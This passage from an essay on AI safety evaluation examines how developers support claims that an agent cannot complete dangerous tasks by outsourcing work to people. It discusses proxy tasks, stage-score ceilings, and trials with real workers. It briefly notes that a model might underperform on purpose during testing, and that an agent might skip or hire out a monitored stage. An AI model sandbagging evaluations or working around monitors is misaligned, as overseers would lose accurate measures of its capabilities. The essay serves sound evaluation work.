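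Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For AI research, it has one threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Another is for substantially accelerating AI progress, which could happen while people still do part of the work. Evaluators of outsourcing could similarly measure how much a mixed team achieves and what it costs.

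Companies have also found it harder to make inability claims. In May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Clymer and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2024, when they rated inability arguments weak in scalability because the arguments would stop working for much more capable systems.

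### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

Evaluators use proxy tasks because running the dangerous task could cause harm. For an inability claim, the proxy has to be at least as easy as the real task at the stage where the agent fails. Otherwise, an agent could fail the proxy and succeed at the real task.

The price survey might break this rule. Its checker has to compare lists with photographs, while another task's result might be easy to verify because it plainly works or doesn't. An agent that is bad at checking price lists could then still check the other task well. Secrecy can have the opposite effect, because if the real task requires hiding its purpose from workers, writing good instructions is probably harder than in an open survey, and the proxy gives the agent an advantage.

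Evaluators can test transfer among harmless tasks. For example, they could measure the four stages on nine tasks, predict the weakest stage and the success rate on a tenth, and then run the tenth. If such predictions were repeatedly wrong, evaluators would have good reason to distrust any extension to a dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues suggest using predictions of this kind as evidence. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly, and they recommend outside review.

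A low stage score can also result from under-elicitation, meaning the evaluator didn't get the agent's best performance. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its plans much better when Bohnet and colleagues gave it careful instructions. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step. A model might also do badly on purpose. Training the agent on good examples of its weakest stage is a useful test for both problems, although it can miss abilities that the examples don't bring out.

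OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. An all-but-one score is therefore a ceiling only for the agent as tested, with its prompts, tools and number of attempts. To claim that the ceiling also applies to the model, a developer has to argue that nobody else will build a much better agent from that model.

### How soon the bound lapses

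A new model can make a ceiling obsolete overnight, especially if the old agent had only one weak stage. Compare two agents whose stages succeed or fail independently:

| Stage scores | End-to-end success | All-but-one ceiling | Success after one weakest stage rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The inability claim is stronger for the first agent today, because its ceiling is 5% and the second agent's is 45%. But a single improvement would let the first agent succeed on most tasks, while leaving the second at 8%. A developer should therefore report all four scores. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by testing component tasks and easier versions of a task. For the first agent, three of the four components would show a thin margin.

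A claim that models cannot do something can lapse quickly. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In August 2026, after a few days of results from an upcoming model, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical ones and may test more often if progress exceeds its safety buffer. OpenAI records foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

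For an outsourcing claim, those conditions should include a new model, better agent software, a larger budget and changes in the labour market. For example, if a website starts selling cheap expert checking, premise 4 can become false without any change to the model.

### Stage tests or trials with real workers

Stage tests are useful mainly because they identify a weak point the developer can monitor. If the claim depends on the model being poor at verification, the developer can test each new model on stored price lists before release. A rising score is an early warning, perhaps before the agent completes any whole task.

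Watching one stage may create false confidence, because the agent might skip that stage or hire someone to do it. Developers can partly address this by testing whether the agent can hire someone for that stage, but they can't list every possible workaround in advance.

End-to-end trials with real workers avoid much of this problem. The agent chooses its own route and workers and corrects its own mistakes, so the evaluator doesn't need perfect oracles or monotonicity. I expect these trials to be more reliable than stage scores for estimating what an agent can do now.

 

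Defenders of stage tests can reply that these trials also have to use harmless proxies, so they have the same problem of transfer. They are also expensive. At $150 per survey, 60 trials cost $9,000, and the roughly 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1% cost about $450,000. If the agent fails them all, the evaluator still doesn't know whether a single improvement would let the agent succeed.

A developer can use the trials to support the claim and the stage tests to decide when to repeat the trials. If the agent's success rate in the trials is clearly above the stage ceiling, the developer should withdraw the ceiling and find out which assumption failed.
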